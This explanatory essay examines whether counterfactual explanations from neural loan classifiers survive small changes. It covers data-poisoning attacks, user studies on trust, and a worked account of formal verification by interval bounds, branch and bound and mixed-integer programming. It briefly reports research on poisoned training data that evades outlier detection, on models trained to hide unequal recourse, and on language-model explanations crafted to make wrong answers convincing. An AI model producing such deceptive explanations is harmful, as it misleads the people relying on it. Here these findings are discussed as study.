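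The attack could also widen the gap between men and women, or between racial groups, in how much they would have to change to get a different decision, but these effects were smaller and often took more poisoned data. Two standard outlier detectors found fewer of the poisoned cases than random guessing would have. The model's accuracy fell as the share of poisoned data grew, which could reveal the attack. An outsider might conceivably slip 80 or 90 invented cases, a 10% share, into a training set of 800 loan applications. A 40% share would take several hundred, which seems much more likely to be noticed.

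## What does a broken explanation do to trust between people and AI agents?

An applicant whose advice fails rarely knows why. An attacker may have altered the figures, the bank may have retrained its model, or her savings may have ended up £50 short. She knows only that she did roughly what the bank asked and it refused her again. Leofante and Lomuscio expect such failures to reduce people's trust in AI systems, which is why they want explanations that come with a proof.

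In a human-neural multi-agent system, people and neural agents interact and communicate to achieve common goals. A neural agent is a program whose behaviour comes from a neural network trained on data. In the loan case, the bank's classifier is the neural agent, and both sides gain if the applicant ends up with a loan she can repay. She can't interpret the classifier's score, so the explanation is her main source of information about how it decides. She responds by changing her finances and applying again.

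Leofante and Lomuscio also studied an agent that recognises traffic signs. Its explanations are semifactuals, such as a darker photograph of a sign that the network still recognises. Such an explanation may lead people to rely on the agent in poor light, even though it gives them no recommendation to carry out.

### From a failed recommendation to a distrusted agent

A broken explanation is claimed to reduce trust in four steps. A person carries out a recommendation inexactly, which Leofante and Lomuscio say is usual in practice. The counterfactual is then no longer valid. The person starts to doubt that the explanation ever described how the agent decides, and so trusts the agent less.

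Attacks and proofs deal with the first two steps. The last two are claims about psychology. They are a better fit for an applicant who earned more than the bank advised than for one who earned less, who may blame herself instead.

Leofante and Lomuscio also note that users can't tell how robust an explanation is. A user with fragile advice therefore has no reason to be more careful than one with robust advice. After one failure, she can't tell which other explanations to doubt, so she may start to distrust the robust ones too.

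### Recourse as a promise

Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues draw on earlier work on recourse, which argued that people have good reason to trust a recommendation only if the decision-maker commits to reversing the decision once they have followed it. They argue that if recourse is a kind of contract, it has to hold despite the ordinary uncertainties that arise while someone carries it out.

Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues give the example of the customer whose working hours fell while she was saving. If the bank keeps its word and lends to her, it may lose money, and she may go bankrupt and struggle to borrow again. If it refuses, her effort was for nothing and she has good reason to trust the bank less. The researchers conclude that the bank should make its advice robust before giving it, since lending and refusing both do harm once the advice has failed.

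This argument is persuasive largely because the customer must follow the bank's advice, perhaps by saving for a year, before she learns whether it works, while the bank risks nothing by giving it.

The bank could promise less by adding "provided nothing else changes", and the customer with shorter hours would then have no claim. But this leaves her with a risk she can't judge, because she doesn't know which changes matter or how large they can safely be. A condition such as "provided your weekly hours fall by no more than two" would be more useful, but to write it, the bank has to know how far the hours can fall before the approval fails. The bank may also find that it has nothing safe to promise, since Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues prove that ordinary recourse can exist for every applicant while robust recourse exists for none.

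The dilemma also depends on the second refusal being well founded. Shorter hours plausibly make repayment harder. But if the network rejects someone because she earned slightly more than advised, the refusal probably has nothing to do with her ability to repay, and the bank could keep its word at little risk.

Existing legal duties mostly concern the reasons for a decision and don't oblige a lender to approve everyone who later follows its advice. In the United States, Regulation B requires creditors who deny credit to give specific principal reasons, and saying the applicant's score was too low is not enough. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation entitles people to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in certain fully automated decisions, though scholars dispute how much explanation of an individual decision this requires. The UK amended its version of these rules in 2025.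 The EU's AI Act adds a right to an explanation of decisions that rely on certain high-risk systems. Applicants may not be able to use that right yet, because an amendment postponed the Act's high-risk duties to December 2027 and August 2028, according to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (July 2026).

### Does a fragile explanation justify a decision?

Hancox-Li (2020), in *Robustness in Machine Learning Explanations*, notes that when a bank rejects a loan application, the applicant is likely to take the explanation as a justification. People expect a justification to rest on real patterns in the world, such as that people who repaid past loans on time tend to repay the next one. An explanation that changes when nothing relevant has changed gives little evidence of such a pattern.

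The argument is based on an idea from the philosophy of science, that agreement between independent methods counts as evidence that a result is real. If two fully independent methods are each wrong 20% of the time, both are wrong only 4% of the time, so a result they agree on is more reliable than a result from one method. Hancox-Li acknowledges that it is hard to say when methods are independent, and models trained on the same data may well share errors.

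Hancox-Li gives two examples of explanations that fail this test. In the first, Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola (2018), in *On the Robustness of Interpretability Methods*, slightly altered a model's inputs. The model's outputs stayed stable, but explanations from LIME and Shapley values, two methods that rate how much each feature contributed, often changed drastically. In the second, Dong and Rudin compared almost equally accurate models of reoffending. Models that gave more weight to race gave less to criminal history. A defendant who is told that race hardly mattered may be getting a true account of one model, but a similarly accurate model would have produced a different explanation.

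Leofante and Lomuscio cite Hancox-Li to support their case, but Hancox-Li uses robustness to mean that several methods or models lead to the same explanation, whereas δ-robustness concerns a single counterfactual and a single model. Part of the argument still applies. Hancox-Li values robustness partly because data contain errors, and a result that survives a small change in an input also survives an error of that size. Suppose the bank approves an income of £55,000 but refuses £55,100. The explanation "Your income was too low" then matches no believable pattern in who repays loans. But a δ-robust explanation can still fail Hancox-Li's test, because an equally accurate model might have led to an entirely different recommendation.

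A fragile explanation may still accurately describe a fragile model. Hancox-Li partly accepts this. Someone who only wants to know how a particular model reached its output, for example to debug it, may not need the explanation to reflect anything beyond the model.

The reply works better for counterfactuals than for LIME. LIME explains a decision by fitting a simpler model around the input, so when its explanation changes but the original model's output doesn't, it is reasonable to suspect the simpler model. A counterfactual doesn't rely on a simpler model, so if the bank approves the recommended values and rejects values £100 away, the classifier itself is behaving erratically. The objection about justification still applies, because the decision is arbitrary even if the counterfactual describes it accurately.

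An applicant who reasons this way would trust the explanation and doubt the agent, which also changes the claimed chain. More robust advice would help her get the loan, but it might keep her from discovering that the classifier is erratic elsewhere.

### What experiments have found

None of the studies that Jiang and colleagues surveyed in 2024 had tested with users whether fragile counterfactuals weaken explanations in this way. No experiment published since appears to have tested this directly, by giving people a counterfactual, breaking it with a small perturbation and measuring their trust before and after. Leofante and Lomuscio named such user studies as future work in 2023. *ConTrust*, Leofante's four-year project on robust explanations, lists twelve publications up to 2025, none with a title that suggests a study of trust.

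In *GAM Coach* (2023), participants pretended to be rejected loan applicants and used an interactive tool until they found a plan they liked. The tool sometimes gave counterintuitive advice, such as lowering one's income to get the loan, and the researchers asked participants to report it. The task was to choose a plan and explain the choice, so the study couldn't show how people react when a plan fails.

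*When AI Persuades* (Fan, Zhang and Yuan, 2026) provides the closest evidence on repeated failure. More than 200 people made decisions using answers and explanations from a language model. Some of the answers were wrong and came with explanations designed to make them convincing. The imagined attacker could rewrite the explanation but not the answer, as a dishonest loan broker can rewrite a bank's advice but not its decision.

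Participants who repeatedly detected misleading explanations gradually lost trust, and a run of honest ones restored it. Trust in each answer depended mainly on its explanation and carried over little to the next task. Overall trust in AI was about the same after the study as before, although a minority trusted it less. These results give the claimed chain only limited support, because people who noticed a problem lost trust but regained it fairly easily. A loan applicant might react more strongly, because she may have spent a year saving and has no run of successes to reassure her.

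The closest result on inconsistent explanations comes from education. *A Human-Centric Approach to Explainable AI for Personalized Education* (2025) describes a study in which learning-science experts saw two models' explanations of predictions about students. Their trust fell considerably when the two explanations for a student were very different, but stayed level when the same information came from human teaching assistants. People may therefore expect more consistency from an AI agent than from a person. However, one of the models also gave more reasons that a teacher could act on, so disagreement was not the only thing that varied.

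Only one of the recent experiments compares different forms of counterfactual. In *Improving understanding and trust in AI*, Röber, Goedhart and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 236 people to four groups and asked them to estimate house prices with the help of an AI model. One group got no explanation, one got ratings of each feature's importance, one got ordinary counterfactuals with a single value per feature, and one got interval counterfactuals, which give a range for each feature. These ranges are close to what a δ-robust explanation offers.

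In the last part of the experiment, participants chose between the AI's prediction and their own. Those with interval counterfactuals chose the AI significantly more often than those without an explanation. The estimated coefficient was 3.989 (p < 0.01), or about 54 times the odds of choosing the AI for a given participant. Ordinary counterfactuals had no significant effect. This suggests that the two kinds of counterfactual differ in effect but doesn't establish it, because one result can be significant and the other not without a real difference between the groups. The advantage of interval counterfactuals disappeared when Röber and colleagues hid three of the ten features. No counterfactual failed during the experiment, so the results cover only how people respond to counterfactuals that work.

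### More trust and warranted trust

Relying more on the AI was sensible in the house-price experiment, since participants tended to make larger errors on their own. But although the interval group trusted the AI more than the other groups did, it was no better at predicting the AI's output.

Explanations can greatly increase trust. *Preliminary Quantitative Study on Explainability and Trust in AI Systems* (2025) measured average trust in a simulated loan-approval task at 2.98 out of 5 without an explanation and 4.22 with an interactive one, a difference of about 1.8 standard deviations. Explanations influenced novices most, and many loan applicants are presumably novices.

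Trust is warranted when people accept a system's correct outputs and reject its wrong ones. In *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026) tested how explanations affect this with five groups of 25 people. Each person judged eight AI answers to difficult science and maths problems, and half of the answers were wrong. When people saw a one-sided argument for the answer, they accepted 66.0% of answers, up from 57.3%. They accepted more of the correct answers (75.0%, up from 60.9%), but the reported accuracy implies that they also accepted slightly more of the wrong ones (about 58%, up from 53%).

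Another group saw arguments both for and against each answer. These participants accepted only about 47% of the wrong answers, and 60.4% of their judgements were correct, compared with 53.8% in the group without explanations. A group that saw the model's raw reasoning also judged 60.4% correctly, but accepted more of both the correct and the wrong answers. With so few people in each group, differences of a few percentage points could easily be due to chance.

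Deliberately misleading explanations can do more damage. In the experiment by Fan and colleagues, participants trusted wrong answers with manipulated explanations almost as much as correct answers with ordinary ones. In an earlier study described by Hancox-Li, Lakkaraju and Bastani generated several explanations of one model for bail decisions. Participants found the explanations that left out race and gender much more acceptable, although all the explanations matched the model's predictions about equally well. Hancox-Li sees a moral hazard because an organisation can choose whichever explanation, or whichever equally accurate model, will please people most. The networks that Slack and colleagues trained to hide unequal recourse could similarly earn unwarranted trust, even if every recommendation worked.

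Losing trust is therefore not always bad. If a classifier does reject people for earning £100 more, a failed recommendation corrects a false belief about the classifier, though it also harms the applicant.

A certificate could also create false beliefs. It proves that one model approves every application within a stated distance of the recommended one, but an applicant may think it guarantees the loan even if the bank replaces the model before she reapplies. Leofante and Lomuscio suggest that users and regulators could use the robustness radius to choose more robust explanations, which assumes they understand what the radius covers. Palod and colleagues' result for two-sided arguments suggests printing a certificate's limits next to its guarantee, but they tested exam answers, and applicants may read a mathematical guarantee differently.

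## How can a verifier prove that no small change breaks an explanation?

A verifier proves that an explanation is δ-robust by working out how low the score can fall anywhere in the box around the counterfactual. If it can't fall below 0, the bank approves every application in the box. An attack computes the score only at the points it visits, so a failed attack leaves the other points unchecked. Bunel, Turkaslan and colleagues (2017), in *A Unified View of Piecewise Linear Neural Network Verification*, make this point by quoting the computer scientist Edsger Dijkstra: "testing shows the presence, not the absence of bugs".

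### An attack that misses

Take a neural network with two rectified linear units, or ReLUs:

h₁ = ReLU(income + savings − 1)

h₂ = ReLU(income − 0.7)

score = h₁ − 3h₂ − 0.1

A ReLU is active when the number in its brackets is positive; otherwise it is inactive and returns 0. As in the linear example, incomes up to £100,000 and savings up to £50,000 are scaled to run from 0 to 1. The unit h₁ raises the score once the two scaled features add up to more than 1, and h₂ lowers it once the income passes £70,000. A network could learn to penalise high incomes from unrepresentative data, although no bank would write such a rule.

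An applicant with an income of £50,000 and savings of £25,000 is at (0.5, 0.5). Both units return 0, so her score is −0.1 and the bank refuses her. It advises her to reach an income of £70,000 and savings of £30,000, which would put her at (0.7, 0.6). There, h₁ is 0.3 and h₂ is 0, so her score would be 0.2.

Suppose an attacker can change each feature by up to 0.07, which is £7,000 of income and £3,500 of savings, and runs a gradient search that starts with an income just below 0.7. Lowering either feature there lowers the score, so the search lowers both and ends at (0.63, 0.53), where the score is 0.06 and the bank still approves. But at (0.77, 0.53), h₁ is 0.30 and h₂ is 0.07, so the score is 0.30 − 0.21 − 0.1 = −0.01. The bank would again refuse an applicant who earned £7,000 more than it advised and saved £3,500 less.

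Trying points at random would seldom find a refusal either, because the bank refuses only about one part in 780 of the box. Attacks on real networks also miss failures. *Evaluating Robustness of Neural Networks with Mixed Integer Programming* (Tjeng, Xiao and Tedrake, 2017) used an exact search on networks that classify handwritten digits and small colour photographs, and found more adversarial examples than a strong gradient attack did.

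### Turning the question round

To check the explanation, the verifier looks for a point that meets three conditions:

0.7 − δ ≤ income ≤ 0.7 + δ

0.6 − δ ≤ savings ≤ 0.6 + δ

score < 0

Any such point is a successful attack, and a proof that none exists is a certificate. Bunel and colleagues treat the search as minimising the score, which is the same problem faced by an attacker who can change the input only by a fixed amount. If the lowest score in the box is positive, it is the margin by which the approval holds. The same method works for a classifier with separate outputs for "approve" and "reject", because subtracting the "reject" output from the "approve" output gives a score.

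Researchers developed these queries to test local robustness, meaning that a network's classification stays the same throughout a small region around an input such as a photograph. Leofante and Lomuscio centre the region on the counterfactual instead. The query is otherwise unchanged, so any complete verifier can answer it. They used two existing ones, Venus and VeriNet, without altering them. For a semifactual that describes another refusal, the verifier searches the region for an approval.

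### Interval bounds

The cheapest proofs work with ranges of values instead of single points. Inside the box, income + savings − 1 lies between 0.3 − 2δ and 0.3 + 2δ. As long as δ is below 0.15, this range is entirely positive, so h₁ is active everywhere in the box and has the same range. The number in the brackets of h₂ lies between −δ and δ, so h₂ lies between 0 and δ. Combining the smallest h₁ with the largest h₂ gives:

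score ≥ (0.3 − 2δ) − 3δ − 0.1 = 0.2 − 5δ

The right-hand side is at least 0 for any δ up to 0.04. This certifies the advice for errors of up to £4,000 in income and £2,000 in savings.

For larger boxes, the calculation is inconclusive. At δ = 0.06 the bound is −0.1, although no application in that box scores that low. The bound is too low because h₁ is smallest when the income is 0.7 − δ, while h₂ is largest when it is 0.7 + δ. No applicant can have both incomes, but interval arithmetic handles each unit separately and ignores that both depend on the same income. Tjeng and colleagues note that loose bounds on one unit lead to looser bounds on the units after it, so the error grows in networks with more layers.

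### Splitting the box

One remedy is to cut the box into pieces and calculate a bound for each. If the bank approves every point in each piece, it approves every point in the box. The table shows this for δ = 0.06, using only intervals. Savings range from 0.54 to 0.66 in every piece, and the verifier halves any piece with a negative bound.

| Income range | Smallest h₁ | Largest h₂ | Lower bound on score | Result |
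|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.64 to 0.76 | 0.18 | 0.06 | −0.10 | split |
| 0.64 to 0.70 | 0.18 | 0 | 0.08 | proved |
| 0.70 to 0.76 | 0.24 | 0.06 | −0.04 | split |
| 0.70 to 0.73 | 0.24 | 0.03 | 0.05 | proved |
| 0.73 to 0.76 | 0.27 | 0.06 | −0.01 | split |
| 0.73 to 0.745 | 0.27 | 0.045 | 0.035 | proved |
| 0.745 to 0.76 | 0.285 | 0.06 | 0.005 | proved |

The four proved pieces cover the whole box, so the explanation is δ-robust for δ = 0.06.

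A single cut is enough if the verifier also uses the formula that the network computes on each side. For incomes up to 0.7, h₂ is 0 and the score is income + savings − 1.1. Its lowest value in the box is 0.2 − 2δ. For incomes above 0.7, h₂ equals income − 0.7, and the formula becomes:

score = (income + savings − 1) − 3 · (income − 0.7) − 0.1 = −2 · income + savings + 1

The lowest value here is 0.2 − 3δ, at the highest income and the lowest savings. With δ = 0.06, the two minimums are 0.08 and 0.02, which proves that the explanation is robust within that box. With δ = 0.07, they are 0.06 and −0.01, and the negative one gives an attack at (0.77, 0.53), the point that the gradient search missed. A verifier repeats this calculation for different values of δ to find the largest change that an explanation can withstand.

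This procedure is called branch and bound. In Bunel and colleagues' version, the program keeps a list of unsettled pieces. For each piece, it calculates a lower bound on the score and also evaluates the network at actual points. It discards the piece if the lower bound is positive and stops if an actual point has a negative score. Otherwise it splits the piece and continues. *Faster Verified Explanations for Neural Networks* (De Palma, Dolcetti and Urban, 2026) describes a version that searches each piece for a failing point before calculating its bound. This search is an attack, and if it quickly finds a failing point, the program doesn't have to attempt a proof.

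A verifier can split on a feature, as the table does, or on a ReLU, which means considering the inputs that activate it separately from those that don't. In the loan network, splitting on h₂ is the same as cutting the income range at 0.7. De Palma and colleagues consider splitting on ReLUs more effective when there are many features. This splitting also has to end, because once every ReLU is fixed as active or inactive, the network is linear on that piece. Linear programming, a standard method for optimising a linear formula under linear constraints, can then find the exact minimum.

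The verifier only needs to split units that can be either active or inactive within the box. In the loan network, h₁ is active throughout the box, so the verifier can replace it with income + savings − 1. If a unit is inactive throughout, the verifier can replace it with 0. *Introduction to Neural Network Verification* (2021) adds that developers can train a network so that most of its units stay in one state.

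Small boxes help for the same reason, since fewer units change state inside them. Tjeng and colleagues measured this on a digit classifier trained to resist perturbations. Their solver examined an average of about two cases per image when they calculated the bounds on each unit from the small box around the image, compared with about 650 when they used the whole range of possible images.

### Replacing the kink with straight lines

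Each additional split can double the number of pieces, so it pays to get a better bound from each piece first. A linear relaxation does this by replacing the ReLU with a few straight-line constraints. Let z be the number in the brackets of a unit h, and suppose z can range from a negative number l to a positive number u. The constraints are:

h ≥ 0

h ≥ z

h ≤ u · (z − l) / (u − l)

On a graph of h against z, these constraints enclose a triangle. The real ReLU runs along the two lower sides, and the third constraint is the straight line joining their ends. The relaxed problem allows every combination of values that the network can produce, along with some that it can't, so if the relaxed problem has no negative score, the network has none either. Linear programming can find the lowest relaxed score quickly because all the constraints are linear.

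For h₂, l is −δ and u is δ, so the third constraint is h₂ ≤ (income − 0.7 + δ)/2. Substituting this into the score gives:

score ≥ −0.5 · income + savings − 0.05 − 1.5δ

The right-hand side is lowest at an income of 0.7 + δ and savings of 0.6 − δ, where it equals 0.2 − 3δ, so the relaxation proves the explanation robust for δ = 0.06 without any split. It gives a tighter bound than intervals because it preserves h₂'s dependence on income. The bound is exact here because the upper line meets the ReLU at both ends of the income range, and the worst case occurs at one of them.

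The bound depends on the choice of constraints. Bunel and colleagues compare two early verifiers. Planet uses the triangle, whereas Reluplex replaces the triangle's sloping upper side with the flat limit h ≤ u. On the loan network, that limit gives a bound of 0.2 − 5δ, which is no better than the one from intervals.

Even the triangle relaxation can be too loose to certify a robust explanation. Suppose a third unit adds 3 · ReLU(income − 0.75) to the score, which stops the penalty on income from growing beyond £75,000. In a box with δ = 0.09, the lowest real score is 0.01, so the explanation is robust. The relaxation gives a lower bound of −0.05, reached at an income of 0.75, where it allows h₂ to be 0.07 although the real unit returns 0.05. If the verifier splits on h₂, the relaxation gives lower bounds of 0.02 and 0.01 for the two pieces, and because both are positive, the verifier can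 certify the explanation.

### One ReLU as four inequalities

A verifier can also leave the splitting to a general-purpose solver. Mixed-integer programming is linear programming in which some variables may take only whole-number values. Tjeng and colleagues give each ReLU whose state is uncertain a variable a, which must be 0 or 1, and describe the unit by four inequalities:

h ≥ 0

h ≥ z

h ≤ u · a

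h ≤ z − l · (1 − a)

If a is 1, the fourth inequality becomes h ≤ z. Since h ≥ z also holds, h equals z, and z can't be negative because h can't be. This is the active state. If a is 0, the third inequality becomes h ≤ 0, so h is 0 and z can't be positive. This is the inactive state, and the fourth inequality has no effect because z is never below l. The four inequalities therefore allow exactly the values that a ReLU can produce.

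For h₂ and δ = 0.07, they are:

h₂ ≥ 0

h₂ ≥ income − 0.7

h₂ ≤ 0.07 · a

h₂ ≤ income − 0.7 + 0.07 · (1 − a)

The verifier adds the limits of the box and the equation h₁ = income + savings − 1, then has the solver minimise h₁ − 3h₂ − 0.1. With a = 0, the lowest score is 0.06, at the point (0.63, 0.53) where the gradient search ended. With a = 1, it is −0.01, at (0.77, 0.53). The solver returns the lower score, which is negative, so the explanation is not δ-robust for δ = 0.07.

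The bounds l and u must hold for every input in the box. If they were too narrow, the inequalities would exclude real applications, and the verifier could miss a failure. If they are wider than necessary, the proof is still correct, but the solver has to do more computation. Tjeng and colleagues start with interval bounds, then use linear programming to compute tighter ones only for units whose state is still uncertain.

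If a can take any value between 0 and 1, the four inequalities describe the triangle. At an income of 0.7, for example, a = 0.5 allows h₂ to be as large as 0.035, although the real unit returns 0. A solver typically starts with this relaxed problem and, if a is fractional in the solution, tries a = 0 and a = 1 separately. This is branch and bound again, where each choice of a selects one side of the kink.

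The solver needs both an upper and a lower bound on the minimum score. The score at any real point it finds is an upper bound, and solving the relaxed problem gives a lower bound. *Strong mixed-integer programming formulations for trained neural networks* (2018) notes that only the lower bound can guarantee robustness, so a method that merely looks for bad points can't provide that guarantee. The paper also gives a tighter description of a single ReLU with several inputs, but the number of inequalities grows exponentially.

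*Introduction to Neural Network Verification* traces verifying a network by describing it with constraints back at least to work by Pulina and Tacchella in 2010. *Towards Fast Computation of Certified Robustness for ReLU Networks* (2018) credits the mixed-integer version to several groups working in 2017. One of those groups included Lomuscio, who later worked with Leofante to apply verification to explanations.

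### Proved, violated or unknown

Interval bounds and linear relaxations are incomplete methods because a negative bound can mean either that the network fails or that the bound is too loose. A complete verifier continues until it finds a proof or a failing point. Branch and bound is complete if it splits on ReLUs until every piece is settled, and the mixed-integer encoding is also complete.

An incomplete verifier can still give a valid proof. The interval certificate for δ = 0.04 is as reliable as one from a complete verifier and takes much less computation. At δ = 0.06, the explanation is robust, but intervals alone cannot prove it.

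A complete verifier can determine exactly what share of a set of test images is vulnerable to small changes. Tjeng and colleagues tested one digit classifier, allowing each pixel to change by up to 0.1 on a scale from 0 to 1. Their verifier found an adversarial example for 4.38% of the test images and certified that the others had none. An attack could have given only a minimum for the share of vulnerable images, and an incomplete verifier only a maximum.

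De Palma and colleagues point out that even a complete verifier sometimes returns "unknown", because users normally set a time limit. They study explanations that list the features responsible for a decision. Earlier methods add a feature to the list if changing it can alter the decision or if the verifier runs out of time before reaching an answer. De Palma and colleagues separate the two groups, so that users can see which features the verifier has shown to matter.

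A bank that verifies counterfactuals should make the same distinction. If the verifier times out, the bank has neither a certificate nor evidence that the explanation is fragile. Recording the timeout as a failure would make the bank's explanations look worse than they are, and recording it as a success would give applicants an unproven guarantee.

### Why a failure is easier to check than a proof

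Leofante and Lomuscio show that deciding whether a counterfactual exists for a given input is NP-complete, and that deciding whether a given counterfactual is δ-robust is coNP-complete.

A yes-or-no question is in the class NP if every "yes" has evidence that a computer can check quickly, meaning in time that grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size. A question is in coNP if every "no" has such evidence. The complete problems are the hardest in their class, because a fast method for any one of them would give a fast method for every problem in the class.

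The bank can prove that a counterfactual exists for the applicant at (0.5, 0.5) by pointing to (0.7, 0.6), whose score anyone can calculate. One point, (0.77, 0.53), is also enough to show that the advice is not robust for δ = 0.07. But no single point can prove that the advice is robust for δ = 0.06.

Both questions are about reachability, meaning whether any input in a region leads to an output in a given range. For a counterfactual, the region surrounds the original application and the range is 0 and above. For a breaking change, the region surrounds the counterfactual and the range is below 0. *Counterfactual Explanations and Model Multiplicity* (Leofante, Botoeva and Rajani, 2023) uses this connection to show that deciding whether a counterfactual exists is hard. If a classifier is not locally robust around an input, some nearby input belongs to the other class, and that input is a counterfactual.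 A fast way to decide whether counterfactuals exist would therefore also decide whether a classifier is locally robust, which other researchers had already shown to be hard.

Katz and others, who developed Reluplex, argued that failures are easy to check because one could guess a failing input and run the network on it. Sälzer and Lange (2022), in *Reachability in Simple Neural Networks*, noticed that this argument left open the possibility that every failing input had far too many digits to write down. Their evidence is instead a list of which ReLUs are active. With those states fixed, the network is linear, and linear programming quickly finds a failing input if there is one. For the loan network at δ = 0.07, the evidence is "both units active". Sälzer and Lange's argument also shows that whenever a failing input exists, there is one short enough to write down.

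To show that reachability is hard, researchers translate a known hard problem into a neural network. They use 3SAT, a puzzle about true-or-false variables. Each condition in the puzzle names three possibilities, such as "A is true, or B is true, or C is false", and at least one of them must hold. The question is whether some assignment meets all the conditions. In the network, an input of 1 stands for true and 0 for false, and 1 minus the input reverses the two. A single ReLU can then test a condition:

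1 − ReLU(1 − x₁ − x₂ − x₃)

The result is 1 if at least one of the three values is 1, and 0 if all of them are 0. Adding up the results counts how many conditions hold, so if every input is 0 or 1, the output can reach the total number of conditions only if the puzzle has a solution. Three inputs of one third would also give a result of 1, so the network needs further units that force every input to be 0 or 1. Sälzer and Lange corrected errors in how the original proof did this.

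Sälzer and Lange prove that the problem remains hard for networks with only one hidden layer and one output, and also when the weights take only three different values. *Complexity of Injectivity and Verification of ReLU Neural Networks* (2024) proves that it is hard to determine whether the single output of such a network stays on one side of a threshold, which is the kind of question a bank would ask. The result holds for any region that contains an open set, which includes every box with δ above 0. Using a small box therefore doesn't make the problem easy in general, although it often helps in practice.

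Verification is difficult because a network with k uncertain ReLUs has up to 2ᵏ combinations of active and inactive units, which is about a million for 20 units and more than 10³⁰ for 100. A proof of robustness has to rule out failure in every combination, since a single failure disproves it. Sälzer and Lange show that if the number of ReLUs has a fixed limit, verification time grows only polynomially with the rest of the problem. The loan network has four combinations, and interval bounds reduce these to two by showing that h₁ is always active.

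A good bound can eliminate many combinations at once, as the triangle did for both states of h₂. But coNP-completeness means that some robust explanations have no short proof, unless NP and coNP are the same class, which most experts doubt. This is a worst-case result, so it doesn't predict how long the proof for a particular credit model will be.

Some papers call verification NP-complete and others coNP-complete, but the two terms are for different questions. *DNN Verification, Reachability, and the Exponential Function Problem* (2023) uses "NP-complete", which fits the question of whether a violation exists. "coNP-complete" fits the question of whether the network is safe. A verifier answers both questions with the same search.

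A breaking change is easier to confirm than a certificate that none exists. An applicant who learns of a breaking change can confirm it by submitting one set of figures to the bank's model. To confirm a certificate, a regulator has to run a verifier again or check a record of every case in the proof. For δ = 0.06, that record is the four proved rows of the table, but for a larger network it may have millions.

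## How large a change can an explanation withstand?

A verifier checks one value of δ at a time. With a certificate for δ = 0.06, the applicant knows that she can miss her income target by £6,000, but not what happens if she misses it by £6,500. To find out, she needs the robustness radius, which a verifier can find by checking several values in turn.

Finding the radius doesn't take many checks, because every application in a small box around the counterfactual is also in every larger box. If the bank approves everything in the box for δ = 0.06, it also approves everything in the box for δ = 0.03. If it refuses some application in the box for δ = 0.07, that application also breaks the explanation for δ = 0.08. As δ grows, the answer therefore changes from "proved" to "violated" only once, at the radius.

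### Halving the range

Binary search uses this fact to discard half of the remaining range with each check:

1. Start with a low value of 0 and a high value at which the verifier has found a failure.
2. Check the value halfway between them.
3. If the verifier proves the explanation robust there, make this the new low value. If it finds a failure, make this the new high value.
4. Repeat until the two values are close enough together, then report the low one.

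For the small network that lowers the score for incomes above £70,000, and the bank's advice of (0.7, 0.6), the lowest score in the box was 0.2 − 3δ. At δ = 0.1 this is −0.1, so 0.1 can serve as the first high value.

| Check | δ | Lowest score in the box | Result | Remaining range for the radius |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.05 | 0.05 | proved | 0.05 to 0.1 |
| 2 | 0.075 | −0.025 | violated | 0.05 to 0.075 |
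| 3 | 0.0625 | 0.0125 | proved | 0.0625 to 0.075 |
| 4 | 0.06875 | −0.00625 | violated | 0.0625 to 0.06875 |

Three more checks narrow the range to between 0.0664 and 0.0672. The exact radius is 0.2/3, or about 0.0667, where the lowest score is 0. Larger networks rarely have such a simple formula for the lowest score, so the search is useful for them.

After k checks, the remaining range is 0.1/2ᵏ wide. Seven checks give the income tolerance to within £100, and fourteen give it to within £1. If the explanation is still robust at the first high value, the bank can double that value and try again.

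The later checks tend to be the slowest, because the lowest score gets close to 0 and the verifier needs tighter bounds to show that it isn't negative. If we use interval bounds and split the income range in half as before, the proof needs two pieces at δ = 0.05, four at 0.06, six at 0.065 and eight at 0.066. On a large network, the last bit of accuracy may not be worth the extra computing time.

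A failing application can save some checks. Suppose the verifier returns (0.8, 0.5) when it checks δ = 0.1. The bank can then calculate the score at points along the straight line from the counterfactual to that application, which takes almost no time. Refusals on this line begin at a distance of 0.0667, so the high value can drop to 0.0667. One successful proof at 0.0666 would then leave a range of only about 0.0001. The line usually won't lead so directly to the worst case, but any refusal on it that is closer than the current high value narrows the range.

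A mixed-integer solver can also find the radius in a single run if it minimises the size of the change, subject to a negative score. But binary search works with any complete verifier, even one that only returns yes or no.

### From the radius to pounds

Incomes in the example run from £0 to £100,000 and savings from £0 to £50,000, so a radius of 0.0667 means about £6,667 of income and £3,333 of savings. The bank advised £70,000 and £30,000. It would approve anyone who earns between £63,334 and £76,666 and has savings between £26,667 and £33,333. The bank should round such figures towards the advice. At δ = 0.0667 exactly, the lowest score is already slightly negative, because the true radius is 0.06666…

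The radius depends on the most damaging combination of changes, which here is a higher income with lower savings. An applicant whose savings are exactly on target can deviate further from the advised income. She could earn up to £10,000 more than the bank advised, or £20,000 less, and still get the loan.

A difference in pounds can also be converted to the common scale. In a hypothetical case from Leofante's tutorial, an applicant asks for £15,000 and learns that the bank would have approved £10,000. He then asks for £9,900, and the bank refuses again. If loan amounts run from £0 to £50,000, the £100 difference is 0.002 on the common scale, so the explanation's radius is below 0.002.

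### A proof from below and an attack from above

A certificate that proves robustness at some δ shows that the radius is at least δ. A successful attack finds a refusal at some distance from the counterfactual, which shows that the radius is smaller than that distance. These lower and upper bounds can come from different programs.

In the small network, interval bounds without splitting prove the explanation robust up to δ = 0.04. A gradient search that starts with an income just below £70,000 lowers both features, and in that direction it finds a refusal only when δ is more than 0.1. A bank that used these two methods would know that the income tolerance is between £4,000 and £10,000, but not that it is £6,667.

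Both a loose bound and a weak attack contribute to the gap here, and its width doesn't show how much each contributes. Restarting the attack from incomes above £70,000 would lower the upper bound, and splitting the box would raise the lower bound. A complete verifier can close the gap if it has enough time.

Until then, only the lower bound is safe to promise. Suppose the bank tells applicants that they have £10,000 of leeway in income and £5,000 in savings because its attacks found no failures closer than that. Someone who earns £77,000 and has £26,500 in savings is well within those limits, but her application fails with a score of −0.01. It would also be wrong to treat the certified £4,000 as the point where the explanation breaks, since no application that close fails.

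The same kind of gap appears when a complete verifier runs out of time. An inconclusive check at δ = 0.065 establishes neither a lower nor an upper bound, but the bank can try smaller values to raise the lower bound and larger ones to lower the upper bound. Larger values may be easier to settle than values near the radius, because a verifier quickly finds a refusal in a box that contains many. For networks with hundreds of thousands of ReLUs, even finding one counterfactual with a verifier can be infeasible, so the range between the bounds may stay wide.

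### The credit and traffic-sign experiments

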